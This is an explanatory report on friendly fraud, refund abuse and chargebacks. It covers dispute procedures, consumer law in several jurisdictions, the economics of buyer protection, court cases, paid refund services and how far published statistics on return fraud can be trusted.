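# Friendly fraud, refund abuse and chargeback gaming by consumers and AI agents

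## How returns, buyer guarantees and chargebacks protect buyers

Friendly fraud occurs when a cardholder disputes a valid charge that they made. Refund abuse is the wider practice of gaining money or goods by making a false claim under a return policy or guarantee, or by using it against its purpose. Both exploit protections that shops, marketplaces, banks and legislatures created for buyers whose purchases go wrong. Most of these protections predate software that shops for people, which can now use them too.

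Suppose a buyer orders a pair of headphones for $100 from a small seller on an online marketplace and pays by credit card. The issuer, the bank that gave the buyer the card, sends the money through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the acquirer, the bank that handles the seller's card payments. The acquirer then pays the seller. Two weeks later, the buyer reports that the headphones haven't arrived. The buyer can ask the seller, the marketplace or the issuer for the $100 back.

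### The return desk and the marketplace

A shop's returns process works best for goods that arrive but disappoint the buyer. If the buyer sends back a pair of $100 headphones, the seller refunds the money and is left with an opened pair, having paid for postage at least once. If the parcel goes missing, the seller has no returned item to inspect, but can check the tracking record, claim against the carrier, send a second pair or refund the buyer.

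If the seller refuses or doesn't reply, the buyer can turn to a buyer guarantee, a marketplace's or card issuer's promise to repay a buyer when a purchase goes wrong. On eBay, a seller has three days to settle a claim before it goes to eBay for a decision (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022, *Designing Quality Certificates*). For a missing parcel, the decision depends largely on tracking. Under eBay's *Seller protections*, a seller keeps the money if they post on time and, before the estimated delivery date, upload tracking that shows delivery. A seller who sent the headphones by untracked post has very little evidence to contest the claim.

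Sellers also have a reason to give in early. eBay awards a Top Rated badge to sellers with few "defects", and until 2016 every claim of a missing or misdescribed item counted as one. Since February 2016, a claim has counted only if the seller failed to resolve it and eBay then decided against the seller. The only other defects are sales the seller cancelled. Hui, Jin and Liu point out that a seller eager for the badge may therefore refund whenever a claim arrives. Defects don't affect Top Rated status until they involve at least four different buyers, so one lost case won't remove the badge. Still, for a $100 order, a refund can cost the seller less than disputing the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

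eBay lets buyers use only one route per purchase, so a buyer who disputes the charge through their bank gives up the marketplace claim and cannot collect twice. If the sale qualifies for eBay's protection against payment disputes, eBay covers the disputed amount and waives the dispute fee.

### The chargeback, step by step

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment. The issuer starts it after the cardholder disputes the payment. The procedure has five steps, though many cases end before the last.

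1. Dispute. The buyer tells the issuer that the headphones never came. In the United States the buyer need not try the seller first, a point that the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* makes explicit in its commentary. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance.) The buyer may withhold the $100 while the issuer investigates, and the issuer may neither try to collect it nor report it as overdue.

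2. Reason code. The issuer translates the buyer's story into a code from the network's rulebook, which sets the deadline and the evidence that counts. Visa has separate codes for goods not received, goods not as described, and online charges that the cardholder denies making. The choice matters to the seller: a tracking record that answers "it never came" does much less against "I never bought it". The network then takes the $100 from the acquirer and gives it to the issuer, and the acquirer debits the seller and adds a fee.

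3. Provisional credit. The issuer may credit the buyer's account for the time being. For credit cards this is optional, because the buyer can withhold payment anyway. A debit card buyer has already parted with the money, so the timing of the credit matters far more, and federal law sets it.

4. Representment. This is the merchant's formal reply, with evidence that the charge was valid: the order record, the tracking, messages from the buyer, perhaps a photograph of the parcel on a doorstep. A merchant who does not reply loses.

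5. Final decision. The issuer reads the evidence first. If issuer and acquirer still disagree after another exchange, either can ask the network to arbitrate, and the loser pays fees that can run to several hundred dollars. Hardly anyone will risk that over headphones, so in small cases the bank whose customer made the claim usually has the last word.

The table follows the money for a credit card purchase, with an assumed acquirer's fee of $20.

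| Point in the case | Buyer | Issuer | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the purchase | Owes $100 | Has paid out $100 and expects it back | Has $100, has sent the headphones |
| Dispute filed | May withhold $100 | Out $100 for now | Still has $100 |
| Chargeback goes through | Owes nothing for now | Has $100 back | Out the headphones and $20, with no payment |
| Seller wins, issuer bills the buyer | Owes $100 again | Even | Has $100, usually still out $20 |
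| Seller wins, issuer absorbs the cost | Owes nothing | Out $100 | Has $100, usually still out $20 |
| Seller loses | Owes nothing | Even | Out the headphones and $20, with no payment |

During representment, the issuer or the acquirer may hold the $100, depending on the network and the type of claim, and the seller often receives none of it until the case closes. If the headphones cost the seller $60, losing the case leaves the seller $80 worse off than if the buyer had never placed the order, not counting postage and the hours spent on the reply.

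The case in the fifth row of the table is more common than one might expect. Mattei and van Wezel (2025), in *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, asked issuers what they do when a merchant sends evidence under Visa's newer rules for disputed charges. The issuers held the cardholder liable in 64% of cases and wrote off the loss in 36%. Only 11 institutions answered, so these figures are rough. The write-offs do fit a bank's commercial interest in absorbing a loss of, say, $100 to keep a customer.

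When a buyer denies making the purchase, who bears the loss by default also depends on where the sale took place. Mattei and van Wezel report that the networks assign losses from fraudulent online transactions to merchants and those from fraudulent in-person card transactions to issuers. The headphones were sold online, so the seller bears the loss by default.

### What the law requires

US statutes set what a bank owes its own cardholder, but none prescribes the chargeback itself. The card network's rules determine how the bank can recover the money from the merchant.

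The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, implemented by the CFPB's Regulation Z, governs billing disputes on credit cards. The buyer has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send written notice of a "billing error". The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Billing errors include unauthorized charges and goods not delivered as agreed, such as late deliveries, wrong quantities and deliveries to the wrong address. They do not include the poor quality of goods the buyer accepted. Under CFPB commentary, an issuer cannot take back a credit after the deadline for resolving the dispute, even if proof then emerges that the parcel had arrived.

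If headphones arrive but sound terrible, a different provision applies. Section 1026.12(c) of Regulation Z lets a cardholder raise complaints about the seller against the card issuer, but under tighter conditions. The purchase must exceed $50 and must have taken place in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of home, which is an awkward test for an online sale. The buyer must also have first tried in good faith to settle with the seller, and the claim is limited to what the buyer still owes on that purchase. Another provision caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50.

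Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E. The 60-day limit is the same, but notice can be oral and the bank has to act faster. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives the bank 10 business days to decide. It can take 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it credits the account within those first 10 business days and lets the customer use the money while it investigates. It may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorized. So a buyer who disputes a $100 debit card purchase can be without the money for about two weeks, after which the bank covers the amount until it decides or recovers the money from the merchant. If the bank finds against the buyer, it can reverse the credit, but it must notify the buyer and honour their cheques for five business days without charging for any overdraft the reversal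 caused.

Regulation E's list of errors includes unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes, but not non-delivery or poor quality. A debit card buyer whose headphones never arrive therefore depends mostly on the card network's own rules. Customers are in a much stronger position when they say someone else made the payment. Benton (2025), in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*, explains that the bank must then prove that the customer authorised it. If the bank can't, it must treat the transfer as unauthorised and apply the statutory limits on the customer's liability. These start at $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and rise to $500 or more if the customer reports it later.

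British law gives buyers more protection on higher-priced goods. Under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, when an item's cash price is more than £100 and no more than £30,000, the credit card issuer shares the seller's liability for breach of contract, which includes poor quality, or misrepresentation. The buyer can claim from either party, even if only part of the price was paid on the card. The Act sets no special deadline, so the ordinary limit for contract claims applies, which is six years in England and Wales. But $100 is less than £100 at recent exchange rates, so a British buyer of these headphones would have to rely on a chargeback, which is not a right under UK statute.

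The European Union's 2011 Consumer Rights Directive lets anyone who buys goods at a distance withdraw from the purchase within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. After giving notice of withdrawal, the buyer has 14 days to send the goods back. The seller must refund the price and standard outbound postage within 14 days of the notice, but can hold the refund until it receives the goods or proof of posting. The buyer normally pays the return postage, and must compensate the seller if handling the goods more than a customer would in a shop lowers their value. Made-to-order goods and some sealed goods are exempt.

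US federal law gives online shoppers no general right to return a purchase because they changed their mind. Shops that accept these returns do so mostly by choice and set their own deadlines. Marketplace guarantees are also largely voluntary, as are several chargeback protections that buyers tend to think of as rights. These are the ability to dispute debit card payments for undelivered goods, Visa and Mastercard's promise that cardholders pay nothing for most unauthorised charges, and a time limit for filing that is commonly 120 days, compared with the statutory 60 days from the statement.

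### Why buyers need protection at all

Unlike a buyer in a shop, an online buyer pays for goods before trying them, relying on a description and a seller who may be a thousand miles away. Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, traces the study of this problem to George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", which showed how sellers' private knowledge of quality can make a market fail even when both sides would gain from trade.

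Tadelis works it through with small numbers. A buyer values an item at $25, the price is $15, and it costs the seller $5 to ship. An honest seller ships, and the buyer comes out $10 ahead. An opportunistic seller keeps the $15 and sends nothing. If p is the chance that the seller is honest, buying makes sense only when

10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0,

which means p of at least 0.6. In a market where half the sellers are honest, nobody buys, and the honest half lose their trade along with the crooks.

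Reputation helps when a buyer and seller may deal twice. A cheated buyer loses $15 once and walks away, while a buyer who finds an honest seller gains $10 twice. If p is the probability that the seller is honest, a buyer who cares about next month as much as this one will take the risk when 20p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, or when p is at least 3/7, about 0.43. An opportunistic seller who values the future enough will behave honestly the first time to earn the second sale. Public ratings extend this incentive to sellers who never meet the same buyer twice, but in practice they are a crude guide. Hui, Jin and Liu report that about 99% of feedback on eBay is positive, and cite work with eBay's clickstream data in which fewer than 1% of buyers ever opened a seller's profile page.

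A guarantee instead reduces the buyer's expected loss. If a guarantee in Tadelis's example let a cheated buyer recover the $15 four times out of five, the expected loss from a dishonest seller would fall from $15 to $3, and the buyer would need a p of only 3/13, about 0.23. Trade would then be possible even in a market where most sellers are dishonest. Whether that is good depends on how those sellers respond to the guarantee.

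eBay provides the best-known test. It launched its Top Rated badge in 2009 and later added a buyer protection programme, and Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, studied how the two worked together by looking at the marketplace without and with the programme. They estimated that buyer protection raised total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%. Sellers improved the quality of what they provided, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate. The extra price that the badge commanded, which Hui, Jin and Liu put at about 3% on the US site, shrank.

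The welfare figure is somewhat uncertain because nobody observes welfare directly and eBay was changing other things in these years. The direction is plausible because a seller who has to repay unhappy buyers earns less from cheating them. The shrinking badge premium is more relevant to the rest of this report. A buyer who can get the money back has less reason to pay extra for a trusted seller, and presumably less reason to check who the seller is.

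Buyer protection does not always make sellers behave better. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2013) studied the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese counterpart of eBay. They argued that protection can lower trust because buyers who feel safe buy from strangers, which attracts sellers who mean to cheat and may tempt others to start. Their transaction data were consistent with this argument. One possible reason for the contrast with eBay is who ultimately pays for refunds. A guarantee punishes cheating if it recovers each refund from the seller, but may not if the marketplace funds the refunds itself or pays them only occasionally.

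### Deciding without seeing

In all of these procedures, someone has to rule on an event that only the buyer, and perhaps a courier, witnessed. Tracking can show that a parcel reached an address, but the bank or marketplace receives the same evidence whether a thief stole the parcel from the doorstep, the courier left it next door, or the buyer kept it and filed a false claim.

When it is unclear whether goods were delivered, the rules mostly favor the buyer. Under Regulation Z, a card issuer may not reject a claim of non-delivery unless it investigates and finds that the seller delivered, mailed or sent the goods as agreed. It can ask the buyer for a signed statement, but not one under penalty of perjury, and it cannot reject a claim solely because the buyer refuses to file a police report. The issuer may also pay the claim without investigating, which is often sensible for a $100 dispute.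 Visa acknowledges that simplified bank procedures sometimes let claims through with minimal verification.

It makes sense for the rules to favour buyers, because an honest buyer cannot prove that a parcel never came, and requiring proof would leave most victims of dishonest sellers with nothing. But honest sellers who cannot prove their side bear the loss. In one UK complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service (*DRN 5008833*), a buyer asked to return a phone but kept it. The seller wanted eBay's payments company to protect him, and an investigator agreed that it should have done more. The company replied that there was no clear evidence that the buyer lacked a valid reason for wanting to return the phone.

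Tadelis's numbers can also illustrate the risk that a guarantee creates for sellers. Without a guarantee, the seller can take the money and send nothing. A guarantee protects the buyer from this, but the seller must now trust the buyer, who can receive the item and claim that it never came. If the claim succeeds, the buyer gets $25 of value for nothing instead of a $10 gain, and an honest seller loses the item and the $5 spent on shipping.

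The buyer may now be a purchasing agent, an AI system that chooses and buys products on a user's behalf and may also seek refunds, under rules that legislators wrote with human shoppers in mind. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, buy products, rate sellers and, in one version, challenge sellers' warranties of quality. The buyer pays a fee for each challenge and earns a reward if it succeeds. Under the instructions, the buyer should challenge a warranty only after receiving a low-quality item that the seller had warranted as high-quality. Unlike someone running such a simulation, a card issuer cannot look up which item the buyer received.

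## What counts as abuse and what does not

Banks can rarely tell whether a customer who disputes a charge is lying or has forgotten the purchase, so card networks, researchers and retailers define friendly fraud differently. The differences are large enough to change the statistics.

### Fraud with and without intent

Visa defines friendly fraud as a dispute of a legitimate transaction that the cardholder, or someone in the cardholder's household, made. The definition does not depend on intent. Visa's examples include a customer who disputes a purchase to get free goods, one who doesn't recognise the merchant's name on a statement, and a family member who uses a saved card without the cardholder fully knowing. Visa also lists disputes about an item's quality among the common scenarios, even though such complaints may be valid.

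In everyday English, fraud means deceiving someone on purpose for gain, and a person who has forgotten a purchase isn't doing that. Mattei and van Wezel stay closer to this usage, and reserve the term "first-party fraud" for consumers who falsely dispute transactions they know they authorised. Their consumer survey gives an idea of how much the choice matters. It asked people whether they had ever disputed a transaction knowing that they or a family member had made it. In the United States, 5% answered that they had because they couldn't pay, 6% because they didn't want to, and 12% that they had been mistaken. The report's headline figure of roughly 10% leaves out the mistaken group. Including them, as Visa's definition would, doubles the US figure to 23%. (Someone who knew about the purchase can't also have been mistaken about it, so some respondents presumably misread the question or remembered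 the purchase afterwards.)

Refund abuse can happen without a bank being involved. A buyer who lies to eBay about a missing parcel commits refund abuse, while a buyer who tells the same lie to a card issuer commits friendly fraud. The term also covers buyers who tell no lie, and the retail trade can be as loose with its terms as the card networks. In *Rethinking return fraud in retail* (2026), an interview published by the US retailers' federation NRF, the head of the returns company Happy Returns separates organised schemes from a "cultural normalization of fraud and policy abuse". He illustrates the latter with two very different groups: shoppers who think it acceptable to bend the rules, and shoppers who send back a decoy instead of the product.

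### Lax care, opportunistic claims and false claims

It helps to ask both what the buyer did and what the buyer said. Suppose someone buys the $100 headphones from a seller with no ratings, without reading the description, because the marketplace will refund a bad purchase anyway. This is lax care, which means taking less trouble to avoid a loss because someone else will bear it. If the headphones turn out to be broken, the buyer's claim is true, and the guarantee exists to pay such claims. Few people would call this abuse, but it still costs somebody money.

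Another buyer takes the headphones on a two-week holiday and then returns them, as planned, under a 30-day no-questions-asked policy. This buyer said nothing untrue, but the claim is opportunistic, meaning that the rules allow it even though it defeats their purpose. A false claim misstates the facts, as when a buyer receives the headphones and reports that they never came.

A false claim is abuse only if it is a lie. It can also be an honest mistake, as when a neighbour took in the parcel and forgot to tell the buyer. Card networks count lies and mistakes together, and one reason is that the seller loses the same amount either way.

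Different remedies work on each kind of behaviour. A false claim conflicts with some fact, so a tracking record or a photograph can in principle expose it, though photographs are less reliable now that software can generate them. Better evidence doesn't help against an opportunistic claim, because the buyer has told the truth. The shop can only change its rules or stop selling to such customers. A claim caused by lax care may look ordinary, because a careless buyer and an unlucky one send in the same broken headphones.

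### Moral hazard before and after the loss

Insurers faced these problems long before online shops did. Moral hazard is the economists' term for how people change the care they take or the claims they make when they are protected against a loss. Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into health economics in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), observing that insurance increases the demand for treatment. Mark Pauly answered in *The Economics of Moral Hazard* (1968) that there was nothing immoral about this. A patient who pays a fraction of the doctor's fee visits more often for the same reason that shoppers buy more when prices fall. Arrow replied the same year that an economy also depends on trust, and works better when people refrain from cheating even if they would gain by it. Their disagreement applies almost unchanged to the returned headphones. Pauly would see the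 holidaymaker as responding to a price the shop set, while Arrow would point out that the shop could set that price only because most customers don't behave this way.

Later writers distinguish moral hazard before the loss, when insured people take less care, from moral hazard after it, when they claim more. Opportunistic and false claims both fall into the second category, so this distinction is too coarse for refunds unless one also asks whether the claim was true.

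A guarantee gives buyers less reason to take care. Suppose that checking a seller's record takes time worth $5 to the buyer and lowers the chance of losing $100 on worthless headphones from 10% to 3%. Without a guarantee, the check is worth making because it saves an expected 0.07 × $100 = $7. If a guarantee repays 80% of any loss, the check saves the buyer only 0.07 × $20 = $1.40, so the buyer skips it. Skipping it saves $5 of effort but raises expected losses by $7, most of which falls on whoever funds the guarantee. If the check took time worth $8, however, skipping it would be sensible even without a guarantee. Some of the care that a guarantee removes is therefore not worth taking, and part of the guarantee's purpose is to spare buyers that effort.

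Insurance can make people careless, but Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) that it can also encourage precautions if the premium falls for customers who take them. Buyer guarantees mostly lack this incentive. The marketplace adds the cost to everyone's prices or fees, so someone who reads seller ratings pays the same as someone who doesn't.

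After the purchase, a buyer weighs different amounts. Let R be the refund, v what the goods are still worth to the buyer, and f the filing cost, which is the time and trouble of making the claim. Sending the goods back pays when

R − v > f.

An $80 dress that is worth $10 to its owner once the party is over, and takes $8 of trouble to return, leaves her $62 better off if she sends it back. With a false claim that the dress never arrived, she keeps it, so v drops out of the sum, but two other costs come in: her discomfort about lying, d, and the expected penalty if the shop catches her, k. The false claim pays when

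R > f + d + k.

Work on insurance fraud focuses on k. In a 1996 model by Pierre Picard, some policyholders never lie, others lie whenever they would profit, and the insurer must spend money to check a claim. If the insurer can't commit in advance to checking claims, some fraud always remains, because an insurer that expected no false claims would have no reason to pay for checks.

Observing the difference between carelessness and lying is harder than modelling it. Georges Dionne and Robert Gagné tried with Quebec car insurance in *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance* (2002). Some policies replaced a stolen car with a new one, typically during the first two years of ownership. Holders of these policies reported more thefts near the end of that period, when an ageing car could still bring in a new one, and Dionne and Gagné read this as fraud. The reading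 is reasonable, though an owner in that position also has less reason to lock the garage. (Their "opportunistic fraud" means an ordinary customer's lie, and is therefore a false claim, not an opportunistic one.)

### Six hard cases

Whether disputing a forgotten subscription counts as abuse depends on what the cardholder tells the bank. Someone who sees an unfamiliar name beside a $12 renewal and reports that they never agreed to it has made a false claim by mistake. Visa would count this as friendly fraud, but Mattei and van Wezel's definition would exclude it. Visa notes that businesses with recurring billing are especially exposed to friendly fraud. A cardholder who persists after the bank produces the sign-up record, or who claims to have cancelled when they hadn't, is lying. One who admits they forgot to cancel and asks for the money back is only asking for a favour.

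When a child buys $200 of coins in a game on a parent's tablet, a parent who tells the bank "I didn't make this purchase" is telling the truth. Visa still classifies this as friendly fraud, in the form of household misuse. The merchant can also be at fault. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint about children's in-app purchases. After a parent entered a password, Apple's store let anyone holding the device keep buying for 15 minutes without entering it again. The parent makes a knowingly false claim only if they deny a purchase they allowed. A parent who leaves a card stored on the tablet because the bank will sort out any trouble is being careless.

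Ordering three sizes of a shirt to keep one, which retailers call bracketing, is not abuse under any definition that takes the purpose of returns seriously. A return policy makes up for the lack of a fitting room, and the buyer is using it for that. Buyers may be less careful when returns are free, since someone who had to pay the return postage might measure first. Bracketing still costs the shop money. German retailers call customers who send back a great deal *Hoch-Retournierer*, "high returners", and the law firm Luther's *Commercial & Litigation* (2016) explains that shipping these customers' orders back and forth can cost more than the sales earn. German law does not restrict the returns themselves, but a Hamburg appeal court held in 2004 that a retailer may refuse to contract with high returners. In 2016 a Cologne appeal court struck down one retailer's clause on closing accounts because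 it could have cut customers off from e-books and audiobooks they had already paid for, but it left the Hamburg principle in place. Two-thirds of the 350 German online shops that the certification company Trusted Shops surveyed in 2013 were excluding such customers.

Wardrobing, such as wearing a dress to a party and returning it the next day, is the standard example of an opportunistic claim. It often becomes a false claim, because many shops take back only unworn clothes, and a buyer who wore the dress but ticks the box marked "unworn" has misstated a fact.

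In Europe, a buyer can withdraw from a purchase but must pay for excessive handling, so courts have had to decide how far a buyer may go in trying out the goods. The German Federal Court held in 2010 that a buyer could test a waterbed even though setting it up greatly reduced its value (Weber, *Zur Wertersatzpflicht eines Verbrauchers bei Widerruf eines Fernabsatzvertrags*). In October 2016 the same court ruled that a customer who bought a catalytic converter online, fitted it to his car and drove off could still withdraw, but might have to compensate the seller for the damage. The German online retailers' association bevh (2016) welcomed the ruling. In March 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that taking the protective film off a mattress does not end the right of withdrawal. It compared the mattress to clothing that a customer has tried on, and pointed out that hotels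 use the same mattress for one guest after another. The German court then applied this ruling to a mattress bought in 2014 (Bundesgerichtshof, *Urteil vom 3. Juli 2019*, 2019). None of these cases involved clothing, but courts would probably treat a buyer who wore a party dress all evening like the customer who drove with the catalytic converter.

Customers often go to their bank only after a merchant has ignored their complaints. If a buyer emails a shop three times about faulty headphones, gets no reply and then files a chargeback that describes the fault accurately, that is not friendly fraud or any other kind of abuse. It becomes a false claim if the buyer reports the purchase as unauthorised because they have learned that banks refund stolen-card claims more readily. If the emails only asked for a return after the deadline had passed, the shop's silence doesn't entitle the buyer to a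 refund, and Visa lists such disputes as return-policy abuse.

A real but trivial defect, such as a hairline scratch inside the headband, is the hardest case to classify. The claim is true, but it is opportunistic if the scratch doesn't bother the buyer and only gives them a way out of a purchase they regret. Nobody else can know the buyer's motive. The European Union's 2019 Sale of Goods Directive avoids this problem by matching the remedy to the defect. A buyer can ask for a repair or a lower price but can't cancel the contract over a minor defect, and the seller has to prove that the defect is minor. Marketplaces that offer either a full refund or nothing give the buyer more reason to complain about the scratch and some reason to exaggerate it.

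### The mattress buyer who wanted a discount

Calling a claim opportunistic assumes that someone knows the purpose of the rule. The German Federal Court had to decide a rule's purpose in case VIII ZR 146/15 on 16 March 2016, described in exali's *BGH*. Early in 2014, a man ordered two mattresses from an online shop that advertised a lowest-price guarantee. While he could still withdraw from the purchase, he found the same mattresses cheaper elsewhere. He asked the shop for the difference and said he would otherwise withdraw. The shop refused, he sent the mattresses back, and the shop kept his money. It argued that the withdrawal was invalid because he had abused his right to withdraw, threatening to use it to enforce the price guarantee when it was meant for something else.

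The court ruled for the buyer, though the shop's argument had some merit. The European directives behind the right of withdrawal justify it on the ground that distance buyers can't see goods before ordering, and this buyer had no complaint about the mattresses. But the court held that a withdrawal is valid if the buyer declares it in time. It reasoned that the legislature wanted consumers to have an effective right that is easy to use and expressly did not require them to give reasons, so a buyer's reasons are in principle irrelevant. The court also held that the buyer did not abuse the right by comparing prices and offering to keep the mattresses if the shop paid him the difference. It saw this as competition, which follows from granting the right without conditions and which consumers may use to their advantage. It left an exception for buyers who set out to harm or harass the seller.

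The ruling is practical because a court can check a date. Examining motives would have forced honest buyers to defend their reasons too. The man's offer also left the shop no worse off, since it could either let him return the mattresses or pay him if that was cheaper. People can still disagree about whether a shop should have to finance a customer's price search.

Anwaltskanzlei Lenné's *Gute Neuigkeiten für den Widerruf von Darlehensverträgen* (2016) called the reasoning in the mattress case good news for borrowers. The firm was suing banks for clients who could still withdraw from their loans because the banks had worded the withdrawal notice wrongly, so the time limit had never started to run. The same reasoning would presumably protect a buyer whose software kept comparing prices for the full 14 days after every purchase. The mattress buyer's conduct wasn't abuse in German law, but a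 US shop whose return policy is voluntary has more freedom to decide what the policy is for and can forbid customers to use it to bargain.

### Refunds for a fee

Paid refund services clearly exist to get refunds for customers who intend to keep the goods, in return for a share of the money. The best-documented example is REKK, a group Amazon sued in federal court in Seattle on 7 December 2023. The details come from Amazon's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2023), so they are allegations, and the figures on scale come from REKK's own advertising.

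A customer would contact REKK before ordering, buy the item in the normal way and leave the refund to the service, which charged a fee of about 30%. On a $1,000 tablet, the customer would get the $1,000 back, pay REKK $300 and keep the tablet at the retailer's expense. The minimum fee was $100, so a customer buying $100 headphones would save nothing. REKK advertised on Telegram, Reddit and Discord and published a list of the shops it covered. Its main Telegram channel had 35,644 subscribers two days before the suit. REKK claimed more than 33,000 customers and 100,000 orders across many retailers.

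REKK also had to earn buyers' trust, the problem Tadelis describes for honest sellers, since its customers were paying strangers who admitted to breaking the law. Much as eBay does, it used public testimonials from satisfied users, which it called "vouches." It claimed to have over 10,000, and Amazon reproduces one in which a user boasted of a $19,000 order.

The service takes over f and most of d, as defined above, so the customer doesn't spend an hour with customer service or personally tell the lie. People would give up $300 of a $1,000 refund, which suggests that those costs are considerable for them, though they were also paying for a better chance of success. Amazon alleges that REKK bribed some Amazon staff to approve refunds. Its suit therefore named seven former employees, along with 20 customers and up to 20 operators whom Amazon couldn't identify.

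The suit had little effect at first. Frank on Fraud's *Amazon Launches Legal Blitz On Pro Refunder Ring*, a post on a fraud-industry blog, found REKK still advertising Amazon refunds days later. Amazon's *Amended Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2024) changed the list of named defendants. Amazon's *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed that April against a similar service called RBK, mentions money judgments "totaling millions of dollars" against other refunders and cites a decision of 7 July 2025 in *Amazon.com v. Does 1-20*. The REKK case has the same name and court, so the judgments probably concern REKK. This isn't certain, because Amazon uses that name for defendants it can't identify, and the RBK case has it too.

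RBK was smaller, with just over 1,000 subscribers, and charged a fee of 15% to 30%. Amazon estimates that RBK stole over $4 million, based on some 2,100 vouches that RBK had posted since February 2023. That is about $1,900 per order, if the vouches are genuine.

Prosecutors have pursued other refund services as criminal enterprises. Amazon cites Justice Department announcements, including those of a three-year prison sentence in December 2024 for a Michigan man who defrauded retailers of more than $4 million, and a 30-month sentence two months later for a member of an organised refunding ring.

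## How common abuse is and how far the figures can be trusted

Court cases like Amazon's document individual schemes. Surveys of merchants and shoppers provide most estimates of how common abuse is. Companies that sell returns services, fraud prevention or help with disputes paid for most of these surveys.

### The 9% and the $76.5 billion

The best-known US figure, that 9% of returns are fraudulent, comes from the National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). In August and September 2025, the federation and Happy Returns, whose service includes checking returned items for fraud, surveyed 358 e-commerce professionals at US merchants with revenue of at least $500 million. They asked, "Approximately what percentage of your returns are fraudulent, excluding bracketing and wardrobing (if applicable)?" The 9% is the average answer among merchants that track such incidents.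 It includes returns of empty boxes and decoy items but excludes wardrobing, such as returning a dress after wearing it to a party.

The federation also projected that Americans would return goods worth $849.9 billion in 2025, or 15.8% of sales. Nine per cent of that is $76.5 billion, a figure that PYMNTS's *UPS-Owned Happy Returns Tests AI to Combat Fraud* (2025) attributes to Happy Returns, citing Reuters. Within days, Knutsson (2025) told Fox News readers in *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge* that retailers "lose" that amount every year.

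Nobody measured a loss of that size. The calculation takes an average from large merchants that track fraud, applies it to every shop in the country, and assumes that fraudulent returns are worth as much on average as honest ones. A shop's loss also differs from the price of the goods. If a customer sends back an empty box in place of the $100 headphones and the shop notices, it can refuse the refund and lose only some staff time. If it pays the refund, it loses headphones that cost it $60, plus the profit on a sale it might otherwise have kept. The calculation also leaves out postage and inspection costs. For all these reasons, the true loss could be higher or lower.

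Some of the abuse comes from organised networks rather than ordinary customers. The head of Happy Returns told the National Retail Federation (2026) that such networks accounted for nearly one in five fraudulent orders in the company's data for that year.

Older figures from the federation don't form a usable trend. Fortune (2014) reported that about 5.5% of returns were fraudulent in the federation's survey of 60 retailers for the 2014 holidays, at a cost of $3.8 billion. A year later Fortune (2015) gave 3.5% and $2.2 billion, and called this a 15% rise. That would put 2014 at about $1.9 billion, half of what the federation had announced. For 2023, Mastercard quotes the federation's figure of $101 billion out of $743 billion, or nearly 14%, but this counts abuse as well as fraud. The Robin Report's *How to Fight the $850 Billion Retail Returns Avalanche* reports that fraudulent returns more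 than tripled in five years, from $25 billion to $77 billion. Comparing the $77 billion with the 2023 figure would instead show a fall of about a quarter.

ConsumerAffairs' *Buy online, return in-store*, a guide to the 2026 holiday season, still uses the 2025 numbers to describe the scale of returns.

Headlines also misstate smaller figures. ReBound Returns, another returns company, examined a million returned orders from July 2025 to May 2026 and classed $29 million of returns as "potentially fraudulent". The headline of Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Retailers Lose $29M to Returns Fraud* (2026) presents this suspected fraud as an actual loss. The headline of Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026) does the same, and also changes dollars to pounds without converting the amount.

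### What shoppers admit

The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns also surveyed 2,006 consumers who had returned at least one online purchase in the past 12 months. When asked about that period, 27% admitted to wardrobing, 21% to sending back fewer items than they should have, 20% to returning a decoy, 20% to tampering with a label and 18% to posting an empty box.

These admissions are just about compatible with the merchants' 9%. Respondents averaged between five and eight returns a year, depending on age. If 6.5 is typical and each admission of the last four tricks represents one return, those tricks would account for about 12% of returns, or less if some people combined two in one parcel.

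The four rates lie within three percentage points of each other, which is odd because falsifying a shipping label takes far more know-how than posting an empty box. That could happen if one group of respondents ticked every option, out of carelessness or for fun. The results also list 45% of shoppers as people who "admit" to bending the truth sometimes, but the question was whether it is ever acceptable to do so. Many people who hold that opinion may never have acted on it.

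Loop, which sells software to online shops, commissioned a similar survey of 1,000 US consumers in May and June 2026. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online* (2026), 31% admitted having substituted another item for the original, and 44% had given a reason for a return that wasn't completely accurate. Giving an inaccurate reason isn't necessarily abuse. A shopper who dislikes the colour but writes "doesn't fit" gains nothing if the shop accepts returns for any reason. But such answers make data on return reasons unreliable, including the finding in Blue Yonder's *Nearly Half of Americans Who Shop With AI Have Returned a Recommended Item* (2026) that size or fit is the leading reason for US returns, at 42%.

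### Friendly fraud, from 43.8% to 86%

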